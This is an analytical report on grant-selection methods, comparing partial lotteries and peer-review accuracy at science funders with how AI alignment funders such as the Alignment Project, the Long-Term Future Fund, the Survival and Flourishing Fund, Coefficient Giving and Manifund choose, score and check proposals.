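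A wider draw loses more citations. Suppose NIH can fund a tenth of its applications, and each percentile point worse in score goes with 1.6% fewer citations, the rate Li and Agha measured. If NIH funded the top 8% outright and drew lots for the remaining places among applications between the 8th and 12th percentiles, its grants would receive about 0.3% fewer citations overall than under a strict ranking. Fang and Casadevall's proposed draw among the best 20–30% would lose roughly 7–14% of citations. It would probably lose a larger share of the breakthroughs, because the link between scores and the most highly cited papers was strongest within the top ten percentiles.

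### Reasons to draw lots anyway

The proof assumes probabilities that funders rarely have. Goldberg and colleagues point out that statistical models of reviewers' errors have often performed poorly, and that funders can seldom check them because they don't learn the true quality of the proposals they rejected. They instead consider a funder that knows only a range for each proposal, such as from its lowest review score to its highest. If two ranges overlap, this funder cannot tell which proposal is better and does not estimate how likely each is to be better.

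Such a funder may want to guard against the worst case. If it has one grant and two proposals with overlapping ranges, picking one outright could leave the better proposal with no chance of funding. A coin toss gives the better proposal an even chance, whichever one it is.

This is a very cautious way to choose, because it assumes the true ranking is whichever one would make the funder's choice look worst. A funder with even a weak reason to prefer one proposal should expect to gain by following it. The caution makes more sense as protection against errors that reviewers share. If they all underrate a certain kind of project, a strict ranking may shut it out in every round, whereas a draw will fund some of it, provided the reviewers let it into the draw. On the same condition, a draw also protects against favouritism.

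The proof also assumes a fixed set of proposals, but a lottery may change how people apply. Goldberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Gross and Bergstrom of how randomisation can curb over-preparation. Under a strict ranking, an applicant can gain by polishing a proposal that is already good, because a slightly better score may take a grant from a rival, even if the polishing improves no research. If everyone above a threshold has the same chance, polishing a proposal that is sure to pass gains the applicant nothing. In practice, applicants are rarely sure of passing, and most applicants in New Zealand reported saving no time.

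Finally, a lottery gives a funder a fair comparison group, as in New Zealand. The funder could use what it learns from the comparison to improve later rounds, but the proof covers only the value of the projects chosen in the current round.

### Who enters the draw, and with what chance

The Swiss rule gives the same chance to every proposal whose range crosses the funding line. Goldberg and colleagues designed an alternative called MERIT, which can give proposals different chances. It sets those chances to fund as many of the truly best proposals as possible, on average, under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range lies higher, which can happen in a plain lottery among all proposals above a threshold.

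The choice between the two rules made little difference for the SNSF's 353 project proposals from 2020. The table compares the rules using two kinds of range.

| Rule | Funded outright | In the draw | Chance in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranges from the Swiss statistical model* | | | |
| Swiss rule | 28.0% | 3.7% | 0.54 |
| MERIT | 28.3% | 3.4% | 0.50 |
| *Ranges from filling in missing votes* | | | |
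| Swiss rule | 5.4% | 26.9% | 0.92 |
| MERIT | 5.4% | 26.9% | 0.75 to 0.94 |

For the second kind of range, Goldberg and colleagues replaced each missing vote with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. Fewer than 9% of the votes were missing, yet the draw grew about sevenfold. A funder's choice of ranges can therefore affect the size of the draw far more than its choice of formula.

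On some data from machine-learning conferences, MERIT selected up to 0.19 more of the top proposals in the worst case, but it was built to maximise that worst-case measure. In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT, the Swiss rule and a strict ranking by the model's estimates all selected about the same share of the best proposals.

Both rules can also give odd results near a boundary. Under the Swiss rule, with the 2020 data, funding 90 grants instead of 89 would have cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.52. An extra grant moves the funding line, and more ranges may cross the new line than the old one, so more proposals compete for the last places.

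Small changes in scores can also cause large jumps in the chance of selection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) simulated draws for talks at two machine-learning conferences. Under either rule, changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance by more than 0.3. A strict ranking can cause an even larger jump, since one point can take a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding.

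Their solution is a smooth lottery, in which a proposal's chance rises in a straight line with its score between two cut-offs. Suppose four proposals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is money for two. The funder could set

chance = 2 × score − 0.6

and treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The chances are then 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to the two available grants. If a kinder review lifts the second proposal from 0.4 to 0.45, the funder has to subtract 0.65 instead of 0.6 to stay within budget, and that proposal's chance rises only to 0.25.

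A gentler slope makes the chances more stable but gives weaker proposals more of the money. The smooth lottery also relies on the scores being meaningful numbers, whereas MERIT uses only the order of the ranges. The smooth lottery therefore suits a funder that trusts its scoring scale but doesn't want a single review to decide the outcome.

### Research quality

Funders have published figures on how lotteries affect applicants, winners and costs, but much less on how good the research turned out to be. The most direct comparison comes from the Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme, which paid up to €120,000 for risky projects in science and engineering. From 2017, a jury chose some of the projects and the foundation picked about as many more by lot.

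Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes the first such round. The foundation received 594 applications, and its staff shortlisted 119. A jury of eight chose 17 of these, including one that a member forced through with a "wild card", a form of champion vote. The jury rejected 34. The other 85, including the 17 already chosen, went into a lottery, from which the foundation drew 17. Five of those were already among the jury's choices, so the lottery added 12 projects, for a total of 29.

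This design tests the jury well because the 17 drawn proposals were a random sample of everything the jury considered fundable, so their results show what a lottery alone would have achieved. If the 17 proposals the jury chose itself did better on average, its final choice improved on a lottery.

Ulrike Bischler, who supervised the programme, concluded that drawing lots had increased diversity without lowering quality. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* quotes her as saying that 60% of the projects in each group produced publications, and reports no difference in the number of articles or patent applications. In a later talk, she said the effects on careers and later funding were also very similar between the groups. The talk is summarised in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* by DORA, which campaigns for better ways of assessing research.

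Knoke does not report the size of the groups or a statistical test. The foundation made 117 grants in the four rounds with lots, about half of them through the jury. If each group had 58 projects and a publication rate of 60%, the difference between the rates would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The jury's choices could therefore have been noticeably more or less likely to lead to a publication than the projects drawn by lot.

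The share of projects that publish anything is also a poor test of a jury. NIH panels were better at spotting future successes than failures, and a jury with the same skills could match a lottery's 60% and still find more of the best work. To find out, the foundation would have to compare the groups' most successful projects, and with so few projects, one breakthrough could decide the result.

The jury also had little information about each project. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of up to three pages and were not meant to include preliminary work (Röbbecke and Simon 2023, *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*). The foundation recruited jurors as generalists, not topic specialists. Specialists reading full proposals might beat a lottery by more than this jury did.

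Röbbecke and Simon, commissioned by the foundation to study the programme, also surveyed its grantees from 2013 to 2019. No rejected applicants took part. Of the 123 grantees who replied, 70% thought selection by lot risked funding lower-quality projects, although 74% thought it gave risky research a better chance.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the country's main funder of basic research, pays up to €175,000 for projects of up to two years through its 1000 Ideas programme. An international jury decides which of the anonymous applications are fundable, and the fund draws lots for some of the awards. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that citations varied more among 1000 Ideas projects than among projects with the fund's standard grants. The winners' work also became more novel than that of unsuccessful applicants, meaning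 that it combined fields in more unusual ways.

A funder of risky research would hope for more varied results, but the lottery may have contributed little to the variation. The programme asks for radical ideas and tolerates failure, and its grants are smaller and shorter than standard ones. Smaller grants also tend to produce fewer papers, and an average over fewer papers varies more. To isolate the effect of the draw, the fund would have to compare projects chosen by lot with projects the jury picked from the same programme.

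About a fifth of winners told the evaluators that their original approach had failed, though Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the share at around a quarter. The programme's projects have also attracted €47.5 million in further grants, nearly three times what the fund spent on them. This total doesn't show that the fund's money was well spent, since the winners might have raised much of it anyway. FWF plans to keep the programme separate, with "the possibility of partial randomization".

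The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using lots for its Small Research Grants in 2022 and may eventually have better data. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the latest round drew more than 1,100 applications and that about 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold. That puts about 660 people into the draw each round, so two rounds would exceed the roughly 800 researchers that a study like New Zealand's would need to detect a 15% effect on citations.

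The academy had not yet measured research outcomes when it extended the trial to 2028, because grants last up to two years and the trial's first three years were too short to show them. To test its assessors' judgement as well as its grants, the academy would also have to compare the research of higher-rated winners with that of lower-rated ones.

No funder has shown that drawing lots picks research as good as funding the top scores does. The closest test with citation data for rejected work is Wang, where ranking rejected conference papers by mean panel score beat a lottery. But Wang's lottery drew from all eligible rejected papers, whereas funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check, which leaves less room for a ranking to improve on a lottery.

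### Who applies and who wins

A lottery can change who wins by changing who applies or by changing applicants' chances of an award. In the British Academy's trial, the first effect appears to have been larger. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. If their share of awards had risen only in proportion to their share of applicants, it would have reached about 16%, so the change in who applied accounts for about five of the six points. The academy didn't randomise who heard about the lottery, so other changes over the same years may have helped attract these applicants.

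Their share of awards is still slightly below their share of applications. A fair draw could cause this gap only by chance, so if it persists, it must arise when assessors decide who passes the threshold. Rounding in the percentages could also account for some of the gap.

Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German scheme that chooses proposals by lottery and then sends them to reviewers. After the lottery began, submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women rose by 23%. The larger rise in funded projects suggests women also did better once they had applied, though a before-and-after comparison can't prove the lottery was the reason.

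At the Volkswagen Foundation, women led one in six funded projects before the lottery and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Reviewers had never seen applicants' names, so simple discrimination by name cannot explain the earlier gap. Knoke attributes the change to the greater success of early-career researchers, among whom there are more women. Established scientists may write in a way that appeals to juries even when their names are hidden.

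In Austria, applicants' past citations had less influence on who won under the lottery, while signs of novelty in their earlier work had more. The weaker link with citations is almost inevitable, because a fair draw ignores citations along with everything else. A draw can't favour novelty either, so the stronger link with novelty must come from removing a penalty that reviewers would have imposed, from the jury's choice of which proposals to admit, or from chance. Vingre and colleagues call the results indicative, because few proposals reached the draw.

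### Cost

Drawing lots after review brings limited savings, because experts still have to read every eligible application to decide which ones are good enough. The savings come mainly from not arguing over how to rank them. The 55% saving that Bieri and colleagues estimated for the Swiss fellowships came from cancelling the panel meetings, not from the draw itself.

A lottery may also attract more applicants. The British Academy received about 600 applications a round before its trial and says the number has since risen by about 70%. With that increase, the total time spent on applications falls only if each applicant spends over 41% less time. The Volkswagen Foundation averaged 576 applications a round before its lottery and 687 in the four rounds with it, although it also offered more grants in most of those years.

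Drawing lots before review saves reviewers much of their work, because they never see the proposals that lose the draw. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the German scheme cost 68% less than conventional single-stage peer review would have. About half the applicants preferred it to the conventional approach.

Drawing lots after review can lose almost as much as throwing out proposals that nobody has read. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for ten, and scores correlate with results at 0.2, the rough estimate for NIH across all applications. If scores and results both follow a bell curve, the options compare as follows.

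| Procedure | Proposals reviewed | Average result above the pool's average (standard deviations) | Chance that the top-scoring proposal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all, fund the top ten | 100 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Review all, draw ten from the top 30 | 100 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Draw 30, review those, fund the top ten | 30 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Draw ten without review | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Drawing lots before review loses only slightly more quality than drawing from a wide pool after review, and it saves experts 70 reviews. If there is money for only ten projects, though, both methods would usually miss the proposal that reviewers would score highest. A narrow Swiss-style draw would keep the average close to 0.35 and fund the top-scoring proposal, but experts would have to review all 100 proposals.

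## How alignment funders review proposals and what is known of their accuracy

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, ranges from experiments on current models to mathematical theory about systems that nobody has built yet. Very few people decide which of this work gets funded. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate grants in AI safety, the broader field that includes policy and advocacy, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and was about to join another funder.

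### How five funders choose

The Alignment Project comes closest to an ordinary research council. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs it with a coalition of governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 95% of the rejections came at the shortlisting stage.

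At that stage, applicants had about 1,200 words to describe the problem, the planned results and the budget. Staff called research sponsors judged each outline on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled the results for one week after the deadline. Sponsors then had three or four weeks to help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. After that, a separate panel assessed the proposals and a selection board decided which to fund. Sponsors do not sit on the panel, "to avoid advocacy bias", according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

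At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker investigates a proposal, often suggests changes, and writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve. Hazell says grantmakers have to argue for good proposals to people who don't have time to investigate them. Grantmakers also seek out proposals, and may pitch a new organisation to possible founders. The person judging a project may therefore have helped to design it, and so will understand it well but also want it to go ahead.

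The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $35,000. Like the ARM Fund, it scores applications from −5 to +5. The average score needed for funding rose from 2.0 to 2.9 between late 2022 and mid-2023 as money ran short.

The fund's managers mainly try to judge whether an application will reach the threshold, and they score less precisely when the answer is obvious. A 3.5 and a 4.5 may therefore mean much the same thing. This would make it hard to compare the fund's scores with later results, as Li and Agha did with NIH scores.

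The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on donations to AI safety and some other causes. Its evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns giving out money based on their own estimates. If three recommenders rate one project 9, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4 and 4, an average would favour the second, but under this system the recommender who gave the 9 can fund the first, as with a champion vote, and can do the same for many other projects.

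The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that about a tenth of that year's $34 million was allocated using an average of all the recommenders' estimates, and that Tallinn chose how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. Applicants also have to get into the round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had first won a small "speculation grant". The fund leaves these grants to a group of trusted individuals, some of them anonymous.

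Manifund gives experts called regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each to spend on projects they choose. One regrantor's approval can be enough.

| Funder | Who judges | How judgements combine | Conflicts of interest | What emerges about rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Research sponsors, then a panel and a board | Proposals must pass all five criteria; partner funders may add their own scores | The institute "considers" them from the first stage | No individual feedback |
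| Long-Term Future Fund | One manager, plus colleagues who choose to score | Average score against a threshold | By default, managers with close ties stay out of the decision | Fictionalised near misses |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to 12 recommenders in 2025 | Recommenders take turns giving out money | Recommenders declare ties and cannot fund those applicants | Anonymous comments to applicants; a public list of winners |
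| Coefficient Giving | One grantmaker, then senior staff | Senior staff act on a written recommendation | Staff disclose ties but need not always withdraw | Brief letters to at least some applicants |
| Manifund | One regrantor | No need to combine | Regrantors may fund people they have mentored | Proposals still seeking money are public |

The Alignment Project's guidance does not specify how many panel members read each proposal, or whether they score it before discussing it. At most of the other funders, reviewers influence each other. Colleagues at the Long-Term Future Fund score after the lead manager, and at the ARM Fund they read the lead's assessment first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders adjust their estimates as they discuss them. Senior staff at Coefficient Giving mostly see the case that one colleague has made. Manifund's regrantors can decide alone, but they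 can see which projects other regrantors have backed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes figures that give some idea of how much its recommenders differ. In 2025 it split them into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three, though all of them could fund any eligible applicant. Of the 88 awards it listed, the Main Track contributed to 60 and the Freedom Track to 71. Both contributed to 46, and all three tracks contributed to nine. The tracks also gave some applicants very different amounts. PIBBSS, which supports alignment researchers, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track, while SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, got $77,000 from the Freedom Track and $1,423,000 from the Main Track.

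These figures overstate the disagreement, because the tracks had different aims and because once one recommender has given a project most of what it needs, others have less reason to add to it. But an applicant's success can still depend on one or two people. The fund tells rejected applicants that recommenders change every round, so a new application will probably reach people with different opinions.

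### Ties between reviewers and applicants

In late 2023 four Manifund regrantors together gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his co-founders of Timaeus, an alignment research group. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme. Richardson, a member of Manifund's staff, calls this "the sweet spot for regranting" in the 2025 review *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, because it used Hubinger's private knowledge. NIH, by contrast, bars an applicant's advisers from voting. Favouritism is a less likely explanation because three other regrantors also supported the grant, though they may have relied on Hubinger's opinion.

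Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six Main Track recommenders in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute received $1,607,000 that year, 97% of it from the Freedom Track. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not otherwise discuss it or fund it. The 2025 figures are consistent with such a rule, but they can't show whether the other recommenders favoured a colleague's organisation, as the Swedish fellowship committee seems to have done.

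The Alignment Project has a less direct tie to one of its 60 grantees, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists Bengio among the project's advisers. The published procedure leaves funding decisions to the panel and the selection board, so this overlap is not evidence that he influenced the award.

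Some of the project's funders have a commercial stake in the research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and the AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic and Microsoft as partners. Each partner may score applications by its own criteria. A company might reasonably prefer research it can use, but might also be less keen on work that could embarrass it. The institute has not said how often a partner's scores changed a decision.

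Ties between managers and grantees at the Long-Term Future Fund are more general. One of its managers wrote in 2023 that almost all its grantees were closely involved in the community around existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The managers belong to the same community. Linch Zhang, who assessed applicants for the fund, counted attendance at the community's events as a sign of commitment and rumours of "sketchiness" as a mark against an applicant. Knowing applicants' reputations may protect the fund from dishonest people, but newcomers have no reputation to draw on, and applicants can't respond to rumours they haven't heard.

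Strict rules can also exclude good proposals. ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs for projects of all kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the program turned down some great ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest, and others because the evaluators could not investigate them deeply enough.

### Six people value the same grants

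The most direct test of agreement in this field is the 2022 study *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare how much good nine grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had done. The grants ranged from $100,000 to more than $1 million, and the researchers had about four years of hindsight.

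Each researcher was supposed to value the grants in two ways. One was to compare pairs of grants. The other was to compare each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. They gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The same person's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap.

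After an hour's discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed in the sense that their ranges overlapped, which is easy when ranges are wide. For one grant, the six ranges included 0.1 to 1,000, 48 to 90 and −16 to 54. The first would overlap with almost any positive estimate, and the last includes the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere considers the agreement only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it. He suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants to see whether the agreement depended on who took part.

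Many of the researchers thought a single grant accounted for most of the value. One attributed 71% of the total value to a grant for research on AI governance at Oxford. Most of the group thought several other grants were close to worthless. This fits Karnofsky's view that philanthropy's value comes mostly from rare hits, though researchers who already held that view might have valued the grants this way whatever the results.

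Sempere's own estimate of the value of the Oxford group's work shows how fragile such estimates are. He multiplied a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and a five-percentage-point improvement in the odds of a good outcome. The product is about a 0.16% reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but he reported half that. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, he got 0.52%.

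The experiment was small and informal. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted, gave them a briefing that included some of his own opinions, and held the discussion about a month after the first estimates. One researcher only read the notes of the discussion. More importantly, all nine grants had won funding, so even perfect agreement about their value could not have shown whether Open Philanthropy had turned down better proposals.

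### Looking back at past grants

In 2021 Sempere also reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from late 2018 and early 2019, working mostly from public information. He judged that most had gone as well as expected or better. This is mildly encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and a grant can meet expectations without being the best use of the money.

Manifund's retrospective lists three grants that Richardson thinks went well and others that suited the programme less. Timaeus, the best case, went on to publish several papers and win $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland believes Manifund's money let the team start months earlier and helped it raise the rest of its funding. Richardson thinks the other funding would probably have come anyway, so the main benefit was the earlier start.

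There was more disagreement about a smaller grant, $9,000 from two regrantors towards a survey of alignment research. The survey appeared in December 2024 and got about half as much approval from readers as the previous year's edition. Richardson would still have made the grant, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, is less sure it was a particularly good one. The field is small enough that Gavin Leech, who wrote the survey, had also been one of Sempere's six evaluators in 2022.

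Richardson calls his verdicts "low-confidence hot takes". The verdicts show that individual regrantors can find useful projects early, but a list of selected successes can't show how often they do, or whether a panel would have found the same projects.

Coefficient Giving's record raises the same problem. Hazell's main example is MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and got its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If a few successes can make up for many failures, one result like this could justify many poor grants. But to judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know about the failures and what MATS would have achieved with another funder's money. Hazell says many of the other successes are too sensitive to describe, and admits that this leaves him saying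 "trust me bro".

In 2025, ACX Grants published a review of grants it had made one to three years earlier. Alexander was disappointed to find that people with recognisable credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the difference might be due as much to his selection as to the applicants. If he is better at judging people with familiar credentials, he will pick more of the good ones from that group, and those grantees will do better even if the two groups of applicants are equally talented. Another reader suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress without the money.

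That would be worth doing, but rejection in this field does not always mean a reviewer thought a proposal was weak. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough for Coefficient Giving get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. If such projects later succeeded, their success would show that the funder needed more staff, not that its staff had poor judgement.

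Outsiders cannot easily trace rejected projects. The Long-Term Future Fund has published invented examples of projects it narrowly turned down, each based on one to three real applications. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, also from the fund, mixes narrow rejections with narrow acceptances. These lists protect applicants' privacy and give donors a sense of what more money would fund, but nobody can use them to learn what the real applicants went on to do.

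### Forecasts that will resolve in 2028

*Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, FutureSearch forecast whether somebody outside the project would rely on its new work in a costly and publicly documented way by the end of 2028. It made separate forecasts for three donation sizes, including no donation, at a total cost of $57.

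| Proposal | What has to happen | Money sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators outside the US publicly back its campaign | $1m | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96m | 21% | 31% |
| Timaeus | Two independent safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
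| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |

The forecasts measure uptake, not impact, and FutureSearch warns against reading them as a ranking. A donation to Transluce would raise the chance that two leading AI companies adopt its tool by ten percentage points. A donation to AI Safety Camp would raise the chance that two safety groups adopt a camp project by the same amount, at a fortieth of the cost. This doesn't make the camp 40 times better value, because adoption by the AI companies might matter far more.

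FutureSearch also gave three of the questions, with the same background information, to Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent. Claude Code put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55%, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's own system. For GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to verify how companies train AI, the figures were 28% and 11%. The two systems differed by only four percentage points on Transluce. FutureSearch thinks Claude Code accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters too readily, but Claude Code also found evidence in GPAI Policy Lab's favour that FutureSearch's system had missed.

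Unlike the retrospectives, these forecasts are on record before anyone knows the results. They imply that about six of the 18 projects will succeed if nobody donates beyond what FutureSearch already expected from other funders. Anything from three to nine successes would be unsurprising, so the results will be a weak test of the forecasts. They also can't be used to check the figures that donors care about most, because each project will end up with only one level of funding and nobody will see what it would have achieved with another.

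### Complaints about feedback and experience

In June 2025 the head of an American advocacy group that several of these funders had turned down published a long criticism of them. He had looked up the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also argued that these funders could not learn from experience, because they may not find out whether a grant helped prevent an AI catastrophe until it is too late to use the answer. A malaria funder, by contrast, can see whether cases fall.

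He had an obvious grievance, and his survey relied on public career profiles, but people in the field have confirmed some of his findings. Hazell's job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time role in AI safety after graduate school. The new Corrigibility Research Fund planned to give out $50,000 to $150,000. Its sole manager writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* of being a long-standing alignment researcher but a first-time grantmaker.

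It is less clear how much experience at a traditional foundation would help. NIH's reviewers have far more experience of formal review, but their scores predict results only weakly. Experience is also most useful when people learn how their decisions turned out, and the critic says this field lacks that feedback.

That second complaint is stronger for policy work than for technical research. For technical research, a funder can see within a few years whether a method works on current models, whether other groups adopt it, or whether a trainee gets a research job. None of these shows that the work made a catastrophe less likely, but they can help a funder identify some poor grants. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said their internal checks suggested that retraining grants were often useful, and that they were arranging evaluations by outside groups.

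The critic's main proposal was to award proposals points against written criteria, and grantmakers gave him several reasons for not doing so. One worried that applicants would do things just to score points, such as holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once favoured estimating how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but now thought such estimates were so hard to get right that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Sempere's experiment supports the view that these estimates are difficult, but it doesn't show that unaided judgement is any better.

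A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund in the world had formalised criteria. This is wrong, because the Alignment Project publishes five criteria and requires every successful proposal to meet them all. The manager also said that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. This is a better argument, because reviewers who think differently are less likely to make the same mistakes. But the fund loses some of that benefit when it lets one manager's score and assessment influence everyone else's.

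## What the evidence implies for small, closely connected alignment panels

Nobody has published a test of an alignment panel's scores against later research results, so alignment funders have to rely mainly on evidence from other fields.

### What carries over from public science funders

The arithmetic of averaging applies to any panel. Agreement between reviewers is probably low on alignment panels too, since researchers have found low agreement at American, Norwegian and British funders and at machine-learning conferences, which are the closest to alignment in subject.

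The strength of the link between scores and results is less likely to carry over. The correlation of roughly 0.2 for NIH is with citations, and alignment funders have no agreed measure of success. A paper might be cited often because it makes AI systems more useful, and a company might quietly adopt a safety technique that is never cited. When funders can't check whether reviewers were right, they may be tempted to rely on agreement among respected people instead.

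Alignment funding can attract a large and varied pool of applicants. The AI Security Institute's 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners work in fields as different as economics and learning theory. But a shortage of applicants may still be a problem for other alignment funders, which run smaller rounds, and for topics with only a few research groups.

Alignment research also changes too fast for a funder to follow up as the NIH studies did, by counting papers over five years. The AI models in an alignment study would be long out of date by then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models design machine-learning experiments and found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If progress continues at close to that rate, some two-year projects will lose much of their value before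 they finish. A funder would need to judge its panel on results that appear within a year or so.

Alignment projects can do harm, for example by revealing how to evade safeguards. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 points and a 10% chance of a harm worth −200 points. Its expected value is −11, but a reviewer who overlooks the danger would put it at about 10. If only one reviewer notices the danger, the panel's mean score may still be high enough for funding.

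Funders should therefore check for harm separately, before a proposal enters a ranking or a draw. If one reviewer raises a reasoned concern, someone else should examine the proposal more closely. The concern should not lead to automatic rejection, because that would let the most anxious reviewer veto proposals alone. The check matters most for a lottery, because nobody weighs the merits again after the draw.

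### How shared error weakens a panel

Alignment reviewers often trained in the same programmes, read the same forums and know one another, so they may make the same mistakes. To illustrate how this could affect a panel, we can put numbers into the earlier model, in which a score is the sum of quality, shared error and individual error.

Let the variance of quality be 1 and the total variance of a reviewer's error be 4. If *S* is the shared part of the error variance and *I* the individual part, the mean score of *n* reviewers has a correlation with quality of

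1 / √(1 + *S* + *I*/*n*)

| | All errors independent | A quarter of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| *S* and *I* | 0 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with quality, mean of 3 reviewers | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Correlation with quality, mean of 10 reviewers | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with quality, unlimited reviewers | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With shared error, the panel agrees more and predicts worse. Recruiting more reviewers also helps much less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

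*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two judges' errors. In the right-hand column *ρ* is 0.25, so ten reviewers are worth about three independent ones.

The figure of a quarter is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much error alignment reviewers share. Agreement between reviewers isn't enough to reveal it. If a funder finds that its reviewers' scores correlate at 0.4, the reviewers may share errors, as in the table, and a panel of three would have a correlation of 0.58 with quality. Or they may have independent errors and better judgement, and the correlation would be 0.82.

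There is some evidence that experts in a neighbouring field agree without being right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which idea in each of 45 pairs had worked better in experiments. The ideas were about language models, and some were on alignment. Five researchers judged each pair. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but the majority was right only 48.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

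The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, but the gap is still too large for luck to explain easily. The accuracy figure is less certain because it comes from 45 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each judgement. In a separate test on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had failed, they often preferred it anyway, and averaging can't remove that kind of mistake.

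### Independent scores before discussion

The easiest safeguard is to have reviewers submit their scores before they see anyone else's, because a reviewer who has seen a colleague's score may copy some of its error.

In the NIH re-enactments, discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but not between panels. British data fit this pattern. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analysed 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The initial reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.24. Funding panel members saw those reviews before scoring, and their scores correlated at 0.38, even though they scored only the stronger applications, which would normally reduce agreement. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members use the scale more consistently, but it is at least as plausible that they agreed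 more because they had read the same reviews.

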